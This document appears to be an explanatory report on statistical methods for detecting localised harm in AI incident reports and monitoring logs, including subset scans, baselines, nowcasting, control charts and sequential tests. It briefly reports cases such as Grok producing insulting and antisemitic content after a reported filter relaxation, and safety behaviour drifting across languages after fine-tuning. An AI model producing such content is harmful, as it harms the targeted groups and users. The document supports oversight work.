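# Detecting emerging, localised harm in AI incident reports and monitoring logs

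## What localised harm is and why overall rates miss it

Localised harm is harm from an AI system that mainly affects one group of users or occurs mainly in one kind of use, while the rest of the service runs much as before. It is emerging if it started recently and keeps recurring. The people who look for it (safety teams at AI companies, outside researchers, regulators) have many individual records and seldom know in advance which ones are related.

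Health departments have a similar problem detecting outbreaks, and many of the statistical methods come from that work. Neill's *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection* gives the example of a slight rise in emergency visits at several neighbouring hospitals, which may be the start of an epidemic but can be too small to notice in any one hospital's count or in the area's total. Neill's method, the subset scan, searches for the group of records that is most unusual taken together.

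### Some cases

In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute to a dead actress on Instagram in Kannada, the state's language. Meta's automatic translation turned it into an announcement of his own death (Orie, CNN, *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*). Siddaramaiah complained that faulty translation of Kannada posts was misleading users, and within two days Meta had apologised and said it had fixed the problem (PTI, *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue*, 2025). Most people harmed by a bad translation have less influence than a chief minister, and it is unclear how long the fault would have lasted if it had affected only them.

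An update can also make a model worse in one language but not in another. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a benchmark of questions about women's health, includes a test of a triage model after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. On 540 matched items per language, the fine-tuned model rated nearly everything in French and Arabic as routine, including cases that called for a doctor. Its consistency score still rose, from 0.544 to 0.978 in French and from 0.456 to 0.967 in Arabic, because it almost always gave the same answer. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data can keep refusing harmful requests in English while their behaviour under adversarial prompts drifts in other languages, so a company that tests only in English would miss the change.

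The company could also miss failures if it monitored only languages with little training text, where problems are most expected. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. Averages can also improve while the gaps between languages grow. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks succeeded less often on each new generation of the Qwen vision-language models, but the differences between languages widened. These are all laboratory results, most of them from prompts written to provoke a failure, so they show that a failure in one language is plausible but not how often such failures harm real users.

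Harm can also be local because someone aims it at a particular group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men with social media advertisements. These led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI estimated that the scam probably had hundreds of victims a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, which it could not verify. The operation used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer (a client that connects its own software to the model), far too few to shift a rate computed over all of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a later case in which the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp.

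Sometimes a complaint is local but the fault behind it is general. A Turkish court blocked some content from Grok, xAI's chatbot, over insults to President Erdogan and to religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) mentions that Grok had also produced content that drew accusations of antisemitism. Bianet, a Turkish news site, linked the episode to an update that had reportedly relaxed the safety filters. The fault was probably not specific to Turkey, although a prosecutor acted on it there.

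The fullest public accounts of how a partial failure stays hidden are about poor quality, not harm. On 5 August 2025, a routing bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Users complained from early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. By then two more bugs had appeared, and a routine change to load balancing on 29 August had made the first one worse. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting. Something similar happened with the company's coding tool the next spring, when three changes each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic's *An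 update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

### Thirty flags where four were expected

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a week, and an automatic classifier flags 0.2% of them, about 2,000, as possibly harmful. The operator divides this traffic into segments, each covering one language, one product and one type of harm. One segment has 2,000 conversations, so at the usual rate it should yield 4 flags, an expected count called its baseline. After a model update, the rate in this segment alone rises to 1.5%, which produces 30 flags.

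Judging whether 30 is surprising requires a model of how counts vary by chance. The usual first choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when there are many opportunities, each with a small and independent chance of producing one. If the baseline is b, the probability of exactly k events is e⁻ᵇbᵏ/k!. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation (the typical size of a chance swing) is the square root of b, which is about 45 for the whole service and 2 for the segment.

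| | Whole service | One segment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected flags | 2,000 | 4 |
| Observed flags | 2,026 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 45 | 2 |
| Excess, in standard deviations | 0.6 | 13 |
| Poisson probability of a count at least this high | 0.28 | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The same 26 extra flags appear in both columns. They raise the overall rate from 0.2% to 0.2026%, a change well within ordinary noise. In the segment, so many extra flags would almost never occur by chance.

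An operator that watches only the total, and reacts when it rises three standard deviations above normal, won't react until there are about 134 extra flags. For that to happen, the failure rate in this segment would have to reach almost 7%, or the 1.5% rate would have to spread to more than five segments of the same size. Detection would be harder in practice because real weekly totals also vary with holidays, product launches and changes to the classifier.

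### What the probability means

The figure in the last row is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is that the data contain no unusual pattern, which here means that every conversation in the segment still has its usual 0.2% chance of a flag. A tiny p-value means the data fit this assumption badly. It is not the probability that the assumption is true, and it does not identify the cause, which might be a harmful model, a faulty classifier or a sudden crowd of new users.

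A monitor raises an alarm when a p-value is at or below a cutoff. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is no real pattern. For a single test with a cutoff of 0.05, this rate is at most 5%.

The operator, however, had no reason to look at that segment. If all the traffic is divided into segments of 2,000 conversations, there are 500 to check. If an alarm goes off at nine or more flags, a healthy segment has a probability of about 0.02 of triggering it. About 11 segments will then do so by chance in an average week, and almost every week will have at least one false alarm. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. A blunt remedy is to raise the threshold to 14 flags. The probability of even one false alarm among the 500 segments then falls to about 4% a week, and the segment with 30 flags still triggers the alarm.

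A single badly affected segment is fairly easy to detect if the operator happens to have divided its data along the same lines as the harm. Harm that spans several segments is much harder to detect. If ten segments each have seven flags instead of the expected four, no single segment stands out (p = 0.11 for each), and the total for the service again rises by less than one standard deviation. But together the ten segments have 70 flags against an expected 40, which has a Poisson probability of roughly 1 in 90,000.

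Someone would have to think of adding up exactly those ten. Each segment can be in or out of a subset, so n segments form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Three segments form 7, ten form 1,023, and 500 form about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Neill reports that scoring every subset of just 97 zip codes would take about 10²⁰ years. For many scores, though, a shortcut finds the best subset without scoring them all.

A fast search does not remove the multiple testing problem. In an ordinary week, about 11 of the 500 segments reach nine flags by chance, and a search that can combine any segments will select those over the ten segments with a real problem, which have seven flags each. The real pattern stands out only if the search is restricted, for example to subsets whose segments share a language or a region. With a few hundred such groups to compare, a 1 in 90,000 result is still strong evidence. But as Neill describes,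 a search with too many constraints misses patterns that fall outside them, while one with too few needs a higher threshold and so misses weak signals.

All these probabilities also assume that flags are independent, meaning that a flag on one conversation doesn't change the chance of a flag on any other. Flags in logs are often not independent. For example, if one persistent user had produced most of the 30 flags, the figure of 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ would be wrong.

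Some methods require only a weaker condition, called exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Cards dealt from a well-mixed pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each ace dealt makes another ace less likely, yet every ordering of the pack has the same probability. If records are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, an analyst can shuffle them many times to see how extreme a result chance produces, without assuming a Poisson distribution. A flag rate that climbs steadily through the month breaks exchangeability, because the order of the records then carries information.

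### Who holds the data

Different organisations hold the records useful for this kind of counting. An incident report is a record, made by a user, journalist, company or official, that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Public collections include the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that civil-society databases of this sort gather their material from public channels. Outsiders can therefore study them, but the databases lack data on exposure, which is the amount of use from which the harms could have arisen. A reader who finds thirty reports about one product cannot calculate the rate of reported harm without knowing whether the product had two thousand users or two million.

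Monitoring logs do contain that denominator. They are an operator's own record of how people use a system, with any flags that automatic classifiers attached. According to Stein and colleagues, both the company that builds an application and the host that runs the underlying model receive users' data, though customers often expect the host not to look at it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone can run a copy. The logs may then be spread across many small operators, so that no one can see them all. Access can be limited even within one company. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted when its engineers could read the conversations they needed to reproduce the 2025 bugs.

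The third source is the model itself, whose activations can be recorded. An activation is the numerical output of one unit in a neural network for one input, and a single response involves enormous numbers of them. They are computed on the machines that run the model, so only the host of a closed commercial system can record them, if it chooses to pay for it. Outside researchers mostly have to use open-weight models that they run themselves.

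### Monitoring in practice

The most thorough recent survey of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It sorts remarks from three practitioner workshops, held in spring 2025, and excerpts from 87 papers. It lists the gaps that experts see in monitoring but does not measure how well any company monitors its systems, and some of the gaps may have narrowed since the workshops.

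Several of the complaints apply to the example above. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. Without a baseline, the example would have no 4 to compare with the 30. Operators of distributed systems have trouble collecting their logs in one place. Labels that would show whether an output was really wrong are often late, expensive or missing. Finer segments also put privacy at risk, because they make it easier to identify the people in them.

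Incident reports also have problems. Each database applies its own criteria, and the workshop participants thought that the collections depend heavily on news coverage, which is more likely to report harm to the chief minister than to an ordinary Kannada speaker. Companies have little incentive to report incidents. Automated requests for feedback mostly draw answers from unhappy users, and some of the people affected may not know they can report harm. Participants were also unsure what should happen after someone detects an anomaly.

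One participant asked how to make sure that certain groups "aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event". Rao and colleagues list this as a gap and offer no method for it, but they pass on a suggestion from the literature that useful monitoring techniques may already exist under other names in research outside AI.

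## Turning reports and logs into counts and baselines

The example of 30 flags against an expected four took both numbers as given. In practice, an analyst has to produce them by merging reports of the same event, assigning each event to a segment, dating it, estimating how much use it came from, and working out how many such events to expect. A mistake at any step can create a pattern or hide one, and a later statistical test won't reveal the mistake.

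### Merging reports of one event

The AI Incident Database records events separately from reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes the original design, in which each incident number identifies one event and links all the reports about it. In one early entry, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reports that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were sent to hospital, so a program that compared casualty figures would probably count the two reports as separate accidents.

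*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the database by October 2025. That is about 4.4 reports per incident, but the ratio varies by subject, from 7.5 in the paper's set of self-driving incidents to 3.8 in its set of deepfake incidents (faked video, images or voices). An analyst who counted reports instead of incidents would overstate self-driving incidents relative to deepfake incidents by a factor of about two, because journalists write more about each self-driving incident.

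The database's editors match new reports to incidents by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tried to speed this up in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. Their program ranks existing incidents by how close they are to a new report, and it ranked them much better when it had the full description as well as the title. But a ranking doesn't show whether the report belongs to any existing incident. That is the important decision for emerging harm, because a wrong match would file the first report of a new problem under an old one.

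The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes software that automatically groups news articles about the same event, finds the ten most similar events already on file, and uses a language model to assess whether any of them belong together. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably become a separate event. A harm that leads to a lawsuit in its second month and a settlement in its eighth could therefore be counted three times.

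Merging too many cases into one incident is also a mistake, because the count stays at one however far the problem spreads. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that one translation system can fail many people in the same way, and that even a rare error in a popular chatbot can affect thousands. To keep repeated cases linked but still countable, the database records them as "variants", meaning events with the same cause, similar harm and the same system as a known incident.

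How much to merge reports depends on what the analyst wants to count. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes work to gather scattered reports of an investment fraud called Quantum AI under a single incident number. This makes sense for counting separate schemes, but not for counting victims.

In a monitoring log, duplicates usually come from users. Someone who gets a bad answer may rephrase the question six times and produce six flags. Counting affected accounts instead of flags removes most of these duplicates, although one person can have many accounts. Merging duplicates also does not remove the dependence between separate events that share a cause.

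### Assigning events to segments

The simplest segments come from metadata such as language, product, country or software version. The system records these fields automatically, and they mean the same thing from week to week. But they only divide the data by attributes that somebody thought to record. If a fault affects people who write Kannada in Latin letters, and the log lists their conversations as English, no segment will isolate the affected conversations.

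Classifier labels, such as the type of harm, capture more of what a conversation or report is about, but they include the classifier's mistakes. Abraham and colleagues used a language model to label the database's incidents. Their 75 self-driving incidents include a case in which the Waze navigation app was implicated during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, neither of which is a crash of a self-driving car. The set never has more than four incidents in a month, so a few mislabelled ones can change the pattern of monthly counts.

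Both approaches need categories chosen in advance. A language model can instead form segments from the conversations themselves, and an early example is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic.
2. A second model turns the topic into an embedding.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own centre.
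4. A model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy, from broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

One Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio recovered the right category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics were known. Real conversations are messier, and Tamkin and colleagues say the clustering can work badly for rare topics. Still, Clio found patterns that no single record would reveal. In one cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

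Clustering can also hide a pattern by splitting one behaviour across several Clio clusters, so a rise of 30 flags might appear as a rise of ten in each of three clusters. To protect privacy, the ordinary version of Clio also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, which is where a new harm to a small group is likely to appear. Anthropic therefore drops the size limits when it runs Clio for safety, and lets only a few staff see the results. Outside researchers given only the privacy-protected clusters would miss the smallest ones.

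Newer work aims for stronger privacy. *Urania* (2025) argues that Clio's protections are rules of thumb with no exact guarantee. It proposes an alternative that uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the output, usually by adding random noise. Noise that makes no difference to a cluster of 10,000 conversations can obscure a count of four. The privacy risk isn't only theoretical, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) deals with extracting private information from the kind of summaries that Clio produces.

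Clusters also need a history to provide a baseline. If the operator forms new clusters every week, this week's cluster 212 has no counterpart last week to compare it with. The operator can freeze the cluster centres and assign each new conversation to the nearest one, but then a new kind of use is hidden in the closest old cluster. A cluster may also look unusual merely because the operator used the same conversations to form and test it.

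### Dating events by when they happened

Reports arrive late, some of them very late. For the self-driving incidents, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between the event and the report. The curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports pull up the average. The Quantum AI fraud reportedly began around 2020, but its incident number dates from autumn 2025.

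Counting by report date makes one newspaper investigation that uncovers twelve old incidents look like an outbreak. The choice of date can even reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents rose by about 44% every 37 months when counted by date of occurrence, but fell when counted by date of report.

Some harms have no clear date. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear exactly when the faulty components were first used, and the harm to the families, some of whose children went into foster care, has no obvious end. An analyst might date such a case to the earliest known harm or spread it over several months, but should use the same rule for every case.

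Dating events by when they occurred makes the counts for the most recent months too low, because many of those events have not been reported yet. These are also the months in which an emerging harm would appear. The usual remedy is nowcasting, which divides the number of events reported so far by the fraction expected to have been reported by now. If past experience suggests that only 20% of events are reported within a month, two reports after one month indicate about ten events.

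That estimate is fragile, because a single extra report would raise it to fifteen. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues capped the correction at five times the observed count. They also discarded delays longer than five years and records in which the report came before the event. These exclusions typically removed 8 to 13% of records. Because the longest delays were discarded, the delay model may be too optimistic for the harms that take longest to discover.

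### Three reasons for a rising count

Once the events have dates, a rise can still mean three different things. Each use of the system may have become more harmful, people may be using it more, or a larger share of the harm may be coming to light. The expected number of reports is the product of all three:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The table gives an invented chatbot's figures for one quarter, followed by two ways in which the next quarter might go.

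| | First quarter | Reports double | Harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 16 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total harms | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| Share reported | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Reports per million conversations | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

In the middle column, reports double even though each conversation is as safe as before. In the last column, the product is twice as dangerous but the number of reports stays the same, perhaps because a complaint form has become harder to find.

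Dividing by exposure removes only part of the error. The middle column still shows an apparent 25% rise because a larger share of the harms was reported. Reports per use equal harms per use multiplied by the share of harms reported, so an analyst needs outside information to separate the two, such as a survey of users or an audit of a random sample of conversations. Groups also differ in how readily they report, so the share reported in one segment may not apply to another.

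The measure of exposure has to match the events being counted. Total conversations are a poor denominator for harm from medical advice if most people use the product to write code. If medical use triples while total use and the risk per medical conversation stay the same, the apparent rate of medical harm triples.

Public databases usually lack a denominator, but analysts can track shares instead of rates. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This cancels out overall growth in AI news, but growth in one theme can lower the shares of the others. For example, a theme with 50 of 500 reports has a 10% share. If another theme adds 500 reports, the first theme's share falls to 5%, even though it still has 50 reports.

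An analyst can also adjust for media attention. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfakes with a regression, a fitted equation for the expected count in each month. In simplified form it is:

log(expected count) = constant + time trend + β × search interest + log(exposure)

Search interest is the number of Google searches for "deepfake", on a relative scale, and β measures how strongly the count rises with it. Because log(exposure) has no coefficient of its own, doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. If the observed count divided by the expected count is above 1, the month was worse than expected given use and publicity.

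The adjustment assumes that attention causes reports, so it removes part of the real signal when a serious harm itself makes people search for it. In the fitted model, a one-standard-deviation increase in search interest was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.12).

### Computing the baseline

The baseline for a segment is its exposure multiplied by its usual rate. If traffic in the example segment doubles to 4,000 conversations, the baseline rises from four flags to eight, so eight flags are no cause for concern.

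The obvious source for a segment's usual rate is its own recent past. Suppose flags climb from 4 a week to 8, then 11, then 15. Against a baseline of 4, a count of 15 or more has a Poisson probability of about 1 in 50,000. If an operator averages only the previous two weeks, the growing harm raises the baseline to 9.5 and the probability to 6%. Leaving a gap of several weeks between the baseline period and the week under test reduces this problem, but makes the baseline slower to adjust to harmless changes.

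A baseline estimated from a short history is also noisy. Four ordinary weeks contain about 16 flags, but chance could easily make that 12 or 20, giving an estimated baseline of three or five a week. The probability of nine or more flags in a week is 0.4% if the baseline is three and 7% if it is five. Pooling similar segments makes the estimate less noisy but assumes that they share a rate. If one language has always had more flags than the rest, pooling will make its usual count look like a new problem every week.

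Another option is to compare a segment with the rest of the service in the same week. If a segment normally produces 0.2% of all flags, its baseline is 0.2% of this week's total. Holidays and other changes that affect every segment equally then cancel out. A fault that harms all users equally also cancels out, but an overall rate should reveal it.

The analyst should also check that counts vary around the baseline only as much as the Poisson distribution predicts. A variance well above the mean, called overdispersion, makes large counts more common than a Poisson calculation allows. Abraham and colleagues found variances 12 to 14 times the mean in one analysis, apparently when they counted by report date. For self-driving incidents counted by date of occurrence, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean. Much of the apparent variation in harm can come from the timing of news reports.

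### When the classifier changes

Current counts can be compared with a baseline only if both were measured the same way. Counts from monitoring logs often depend on a classifier, and when operators update it, new counts may no longer be comparable with the baseline.

Suppose six of the segment's 2,000 weekly conversations are harmful. The old classifier catches three of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation, which gives the usual four flags. A new version catches five of the six but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless conversations, about ten. The segment now has 15 flags a week, enough to pass even the strict 14-flag threshold that allows for checking 500 segments, although the number of harmful conversations hasn't changed.

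The operator would probably recognise the cause if the update raised flags everywhere, but classifier errors are often local. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flag rates of Anthropic's safety classifiers with a concern score from 1 to 5 that a Claude model gave each conversation. Across clusters, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The classifiers flagged too many conversations about CVs, security-related programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the concern scores also came from a language model, someone still has to check which measure is wrong when the two disagree.

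An update that enabled the classifier to recognise those translations would produce a sudden apparent rise in one kind of use while barely changing the overall rate, which is the pattern a monitor for localised harm is designed to detect. A new version that works less well in Arabic could also hide a real increase there.

The safest precaution is to run the old and new versions on the same conversations and measure the difference in every segment, not just overall. An operator that has kept its old conversations can also relabel them with the new version and recompute the baselines. The OECD is similarly re-annotating earlier incidents in its monitor, after replacing the monitor's older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024. Until that is finished, a graph that spans November 2024 mixes incidents labelled by two different methods.

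### A check against California's collision records

Few AI harms have an independent count to compare incident reports with. Collisions involving self-driving test cars in California do, because state law requires companies to report each one within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to find out how much an analyst could learn from the AI Incident Database alone.

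The analysis covers 75 self-driving incidents, with 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. There were no incidents in 57% of the months. After correcting for delay, the analysis sorts each month into one of six phases adapted from epidemic surveillance. The phases run from no evidence of harm, through rare occurrence and rapid expansion, to harm that is endemic (persistently present) or once again rare because of effective precautions. A month's phase depends on its count relative to the long-run average and on the slope over three months.

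The results hardly matched the state's records. From January 2019 to February 2025 the database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The monthly correlation was 0.12. Allowing two months for slow news coverage raised it to 0.20, still within the range of chance. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. (The paper counts 85 months in this period and the calendar has 74, so these percentages may not be exact.)

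Some disagreement was inevitable because the state recorded collisions every month, while the database had no incident in 54% of those months. The sources also differ in coverage, since the database set includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars that a human was supervising. A fairer comparison would probably have shown closer agreement, though it is hard to say how much closer.

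In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian and dragged her, and the company suspended operations. In the state's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but someone relying on the database could not have seen that the collisions had nearly stopped.

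Mileage data gave only limited help in interpreting the incident count. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents, and autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The count stayed flat while the rate per mile fell, and the authors take this to suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. That is plausible, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the mileage covers only California, although the incidents are not limited to California.

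### Deepfakes, where nobody counts independently

There is no state register or mileage data for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents, with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025. Reporting delay was a smaller problem, with a median of one day for incidents after 2021. As a stand-in for exposure, they added up the stars of eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. They halved each star's weight every two years.

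Raw incident counts surged in 2023. After adjustments for exposure and media attention, the main analysis placed the change earlier, in March 2022, and found a higher level over the following 43 months. The paper links this to the release of easy face-swapping tools such as Roop, although its appendix dates Roop's viral success to 2023. The date of the change is not firm. In a re-run that tested how quickly the stars should lose weight, the break fell in February 2022 with a half-life of six or twelve months, and in September 2021 with a half-life of two years, even though the main analysis also uses two years.

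Abraham and colleagues describe the shift from a quiet period to a lasting problem as robust because it survived many changes to the model's settings. But every version uses GitHub stars as the denominator, and stars measure programmers' interest, not the number of deepfakes made. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents.

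They conclude that neither their own model nor similar ones can determine risk without expert judgement. To show what an expert could add, they went back to the self-driving reports, set aside the Tesla cases and read the rest with the industry's history in mind. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit after October 2023. This reading assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect how much the cars drive. They acknowledge that it detects changes in deployment, not in how dangerous each car is. They also chose the dates themselves, in the same paper as the collision records, so it is untested whether a panel that had never seen those records would choose the same ones.

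## Testing a fixed list of groups as reports arrive

Once an analyst has counts and baselines, the simplest way to look for localised harm is to list the groups that might suffer it and test each one. The list could include every language, product and age band that the operator records. The analyst will miss harm to a group outside the list unless they also search unlisted groups, but a fixed list makes the false alarm rate fairly easy to control.

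The main difficulty is that reports arrive one at a time, and nobody wants to wait until the end of the year to analyse them. But repeating the test every week brings back the multiple testing problem. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, applied separately to each week's count, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

### Control charts and reporting ratios

Factories have used control charts for this kind of repeated checking since the 1920s. The basic chart plots each week's count against a baseline, with a limit three standard deviations above the baseline. For a segment with a baseline of 4 flags a week and a standard deviation of 2, the limit is 10. If the segment's underlying rate hasn't changed, its count exceeds the limit about once in 350 weeks.

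The basic chart is poor at detecting small, lasting increases because it tests each week's count separately. A segment that rises to seven flags a week exceeds the limit only about one week in ten. A cumulative sum chart keeps a running total instead. Each week the operator adds the count minus a reference value, say 5.5, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. At four flags a week the total keeps falling back to zero, but at seven it climbs by 1.5 a week on average until it passes the alarm limit.

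Both charts need a baseline. Drug regulators often lack exposure data, so they compare proportions within the reports. One such measure of disproportionality is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a given side effect by the same share for all other drugs. The calculation works equally well for a chatbot. Suppose 30 of 200 reports from Kannada speakers concern medical advice, compared with 250 of 5,000 reports from everyone else:

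ratio = (30 / 200) / (250 / 5,000) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

A common rule in drug safety is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a chi-squared test (a standard check against chance) gives a value of at least 4.

Like the OECD's theme shares, the ratio can change when the number of other reports changes. If the operator fixed a bug that had caused 100 of the other Kannada reports, the ratio would double to 6. A surge in medical complaints in another language would lower it and could hide a real problem. The rule also doesn't adjust for repeated checking.

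### Share of reports against share of users

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test designed for reports that keep arriving. It compares each group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of the system's users, μ₀. The administrator of the database has to know who uses the system, at least in proportion, but not how much they use it. The null hypothesis for each group is that

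μ ≤ β × μ₀

where β is a number above 1 that the analyst chooses. If Kannada speakers are 5% of users and β is 2, the test asks whether they send more than 10% of the reports. Groups can overlap, so one report may count for women, for people over 65 and for women over 65. They need not be demographic either. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, and the equivalent for a chatbot would be the software version.

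### The sequential Z-test

The simpler of their two methods counts the reports from each group and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold that grows with the total number of reports. With m groups on the list and an overall false alarm rate of α, the threshold after t reports is:

t × βμ₀ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(m(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

The first term is the largest count to expect under the null hypothesis, and the rest is a margin for chance. The margin includes log₂ t because the analyst checks after every report.

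Setting C to ½, the largest possible standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, gives the finite-sample version, whose false alarm guarantee holds for any number of reports. The asymptotic version sets C to √(βμ₀(1 − βμ₀)), the standard deviation at the edge of the null hypothesis. Its margin is smaller, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports, so Dai and colleagues ignore any alarm before a minimum number has arrived.

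Suppose a list has 29 groups, α = 0.1, and a group with 5% of users is tested at β = 2. After 100 reports, the finite-sample version needs 33 reports from that group to flag it, and the asymptotic version needs 24.

### The betting test

The other method is easiest to follow as a gambler's accounts. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The test records the natural logarithm of her money, ω, which starts at zero and changes with each report:

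new ω = old ω + ln(1 + λ(x − βμ₀))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is her stake, between 0 and 1. The test raises an alarm when ω reaches ln(m / α).

With 29 groups and α = 0.1, the threshold is ln 290, or 5.67. For the group with 5% of users and β = 2, βμ₀ is 0.1. For simplicity, assume the stake is always 1. Each report from the group then adds ln 1.9 = 0.642 to ω, and any other report subtracts 0.105. If the group sends 30% of the reports, each report adds 0.3 × 0.642 − 0.7 × 0.105 = 0.119 on average, and ω reaches the threshold after about 48 reports, about 14 of them from the group.

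In the actual method the stake changes after every report, according to a rule called Online Newton Step:

new λ = λ + 2/(2 − ln 3) × z / (1 + sum of all z² so far), kept between 0 and 1

where z = (x − βμ₀) / (1 + λ(x − βμ₀)). The stake rises after a report from the group and falls after any other, and the adjustments shrink as data accumulate. This saves the analyst from having to guess the size of the harm in advance. In the example above, 1 happens to be the best stake the rule allows.

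An excess close to the limit takes much longer to detect. If the group sends 15% of the reports, three times its share of users, even the best constant stake needs about 460 reports.

### Why frequent checking does no damage

If the null hypothesis is true, the next report has at most a 10% chance of coming from the group. After one bet at full stake, the gambler's money is multiplied on average by at most

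0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

so she cannot expect to make a profit. Changing her stake does not help, as long as she sets it before seeing the next report.

Suppose she quits as soon as she has 290 units. Since every bet is fair or worse, her expected final total is at most the one unit she started with. If she reaches 290 with probability p, those cases contribute 290p to that expected total, so p is at most 1/290. This limit on the probability of reaching 290 at any time is called Ville's inequality. An analyst can therefore check after every report without increasing the false alarm rate.

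With 29 groups, the probability that any of them causes a false alarm is at most 29 × 1/290 = 0.1. Dividing the permitted false alarm rate among the tests in this way is called the Bonferroni correction. It adds little delay here because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. A list of 500 groups would raise the threshold from 5.67 to 8.52 and the wait in the example from 48 reports to 72. An operator that can tolerate some false alarms could instead limit the expected proportion of flagged groups that are false alarms, an approach that *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) discusses for finding AI behaviours.

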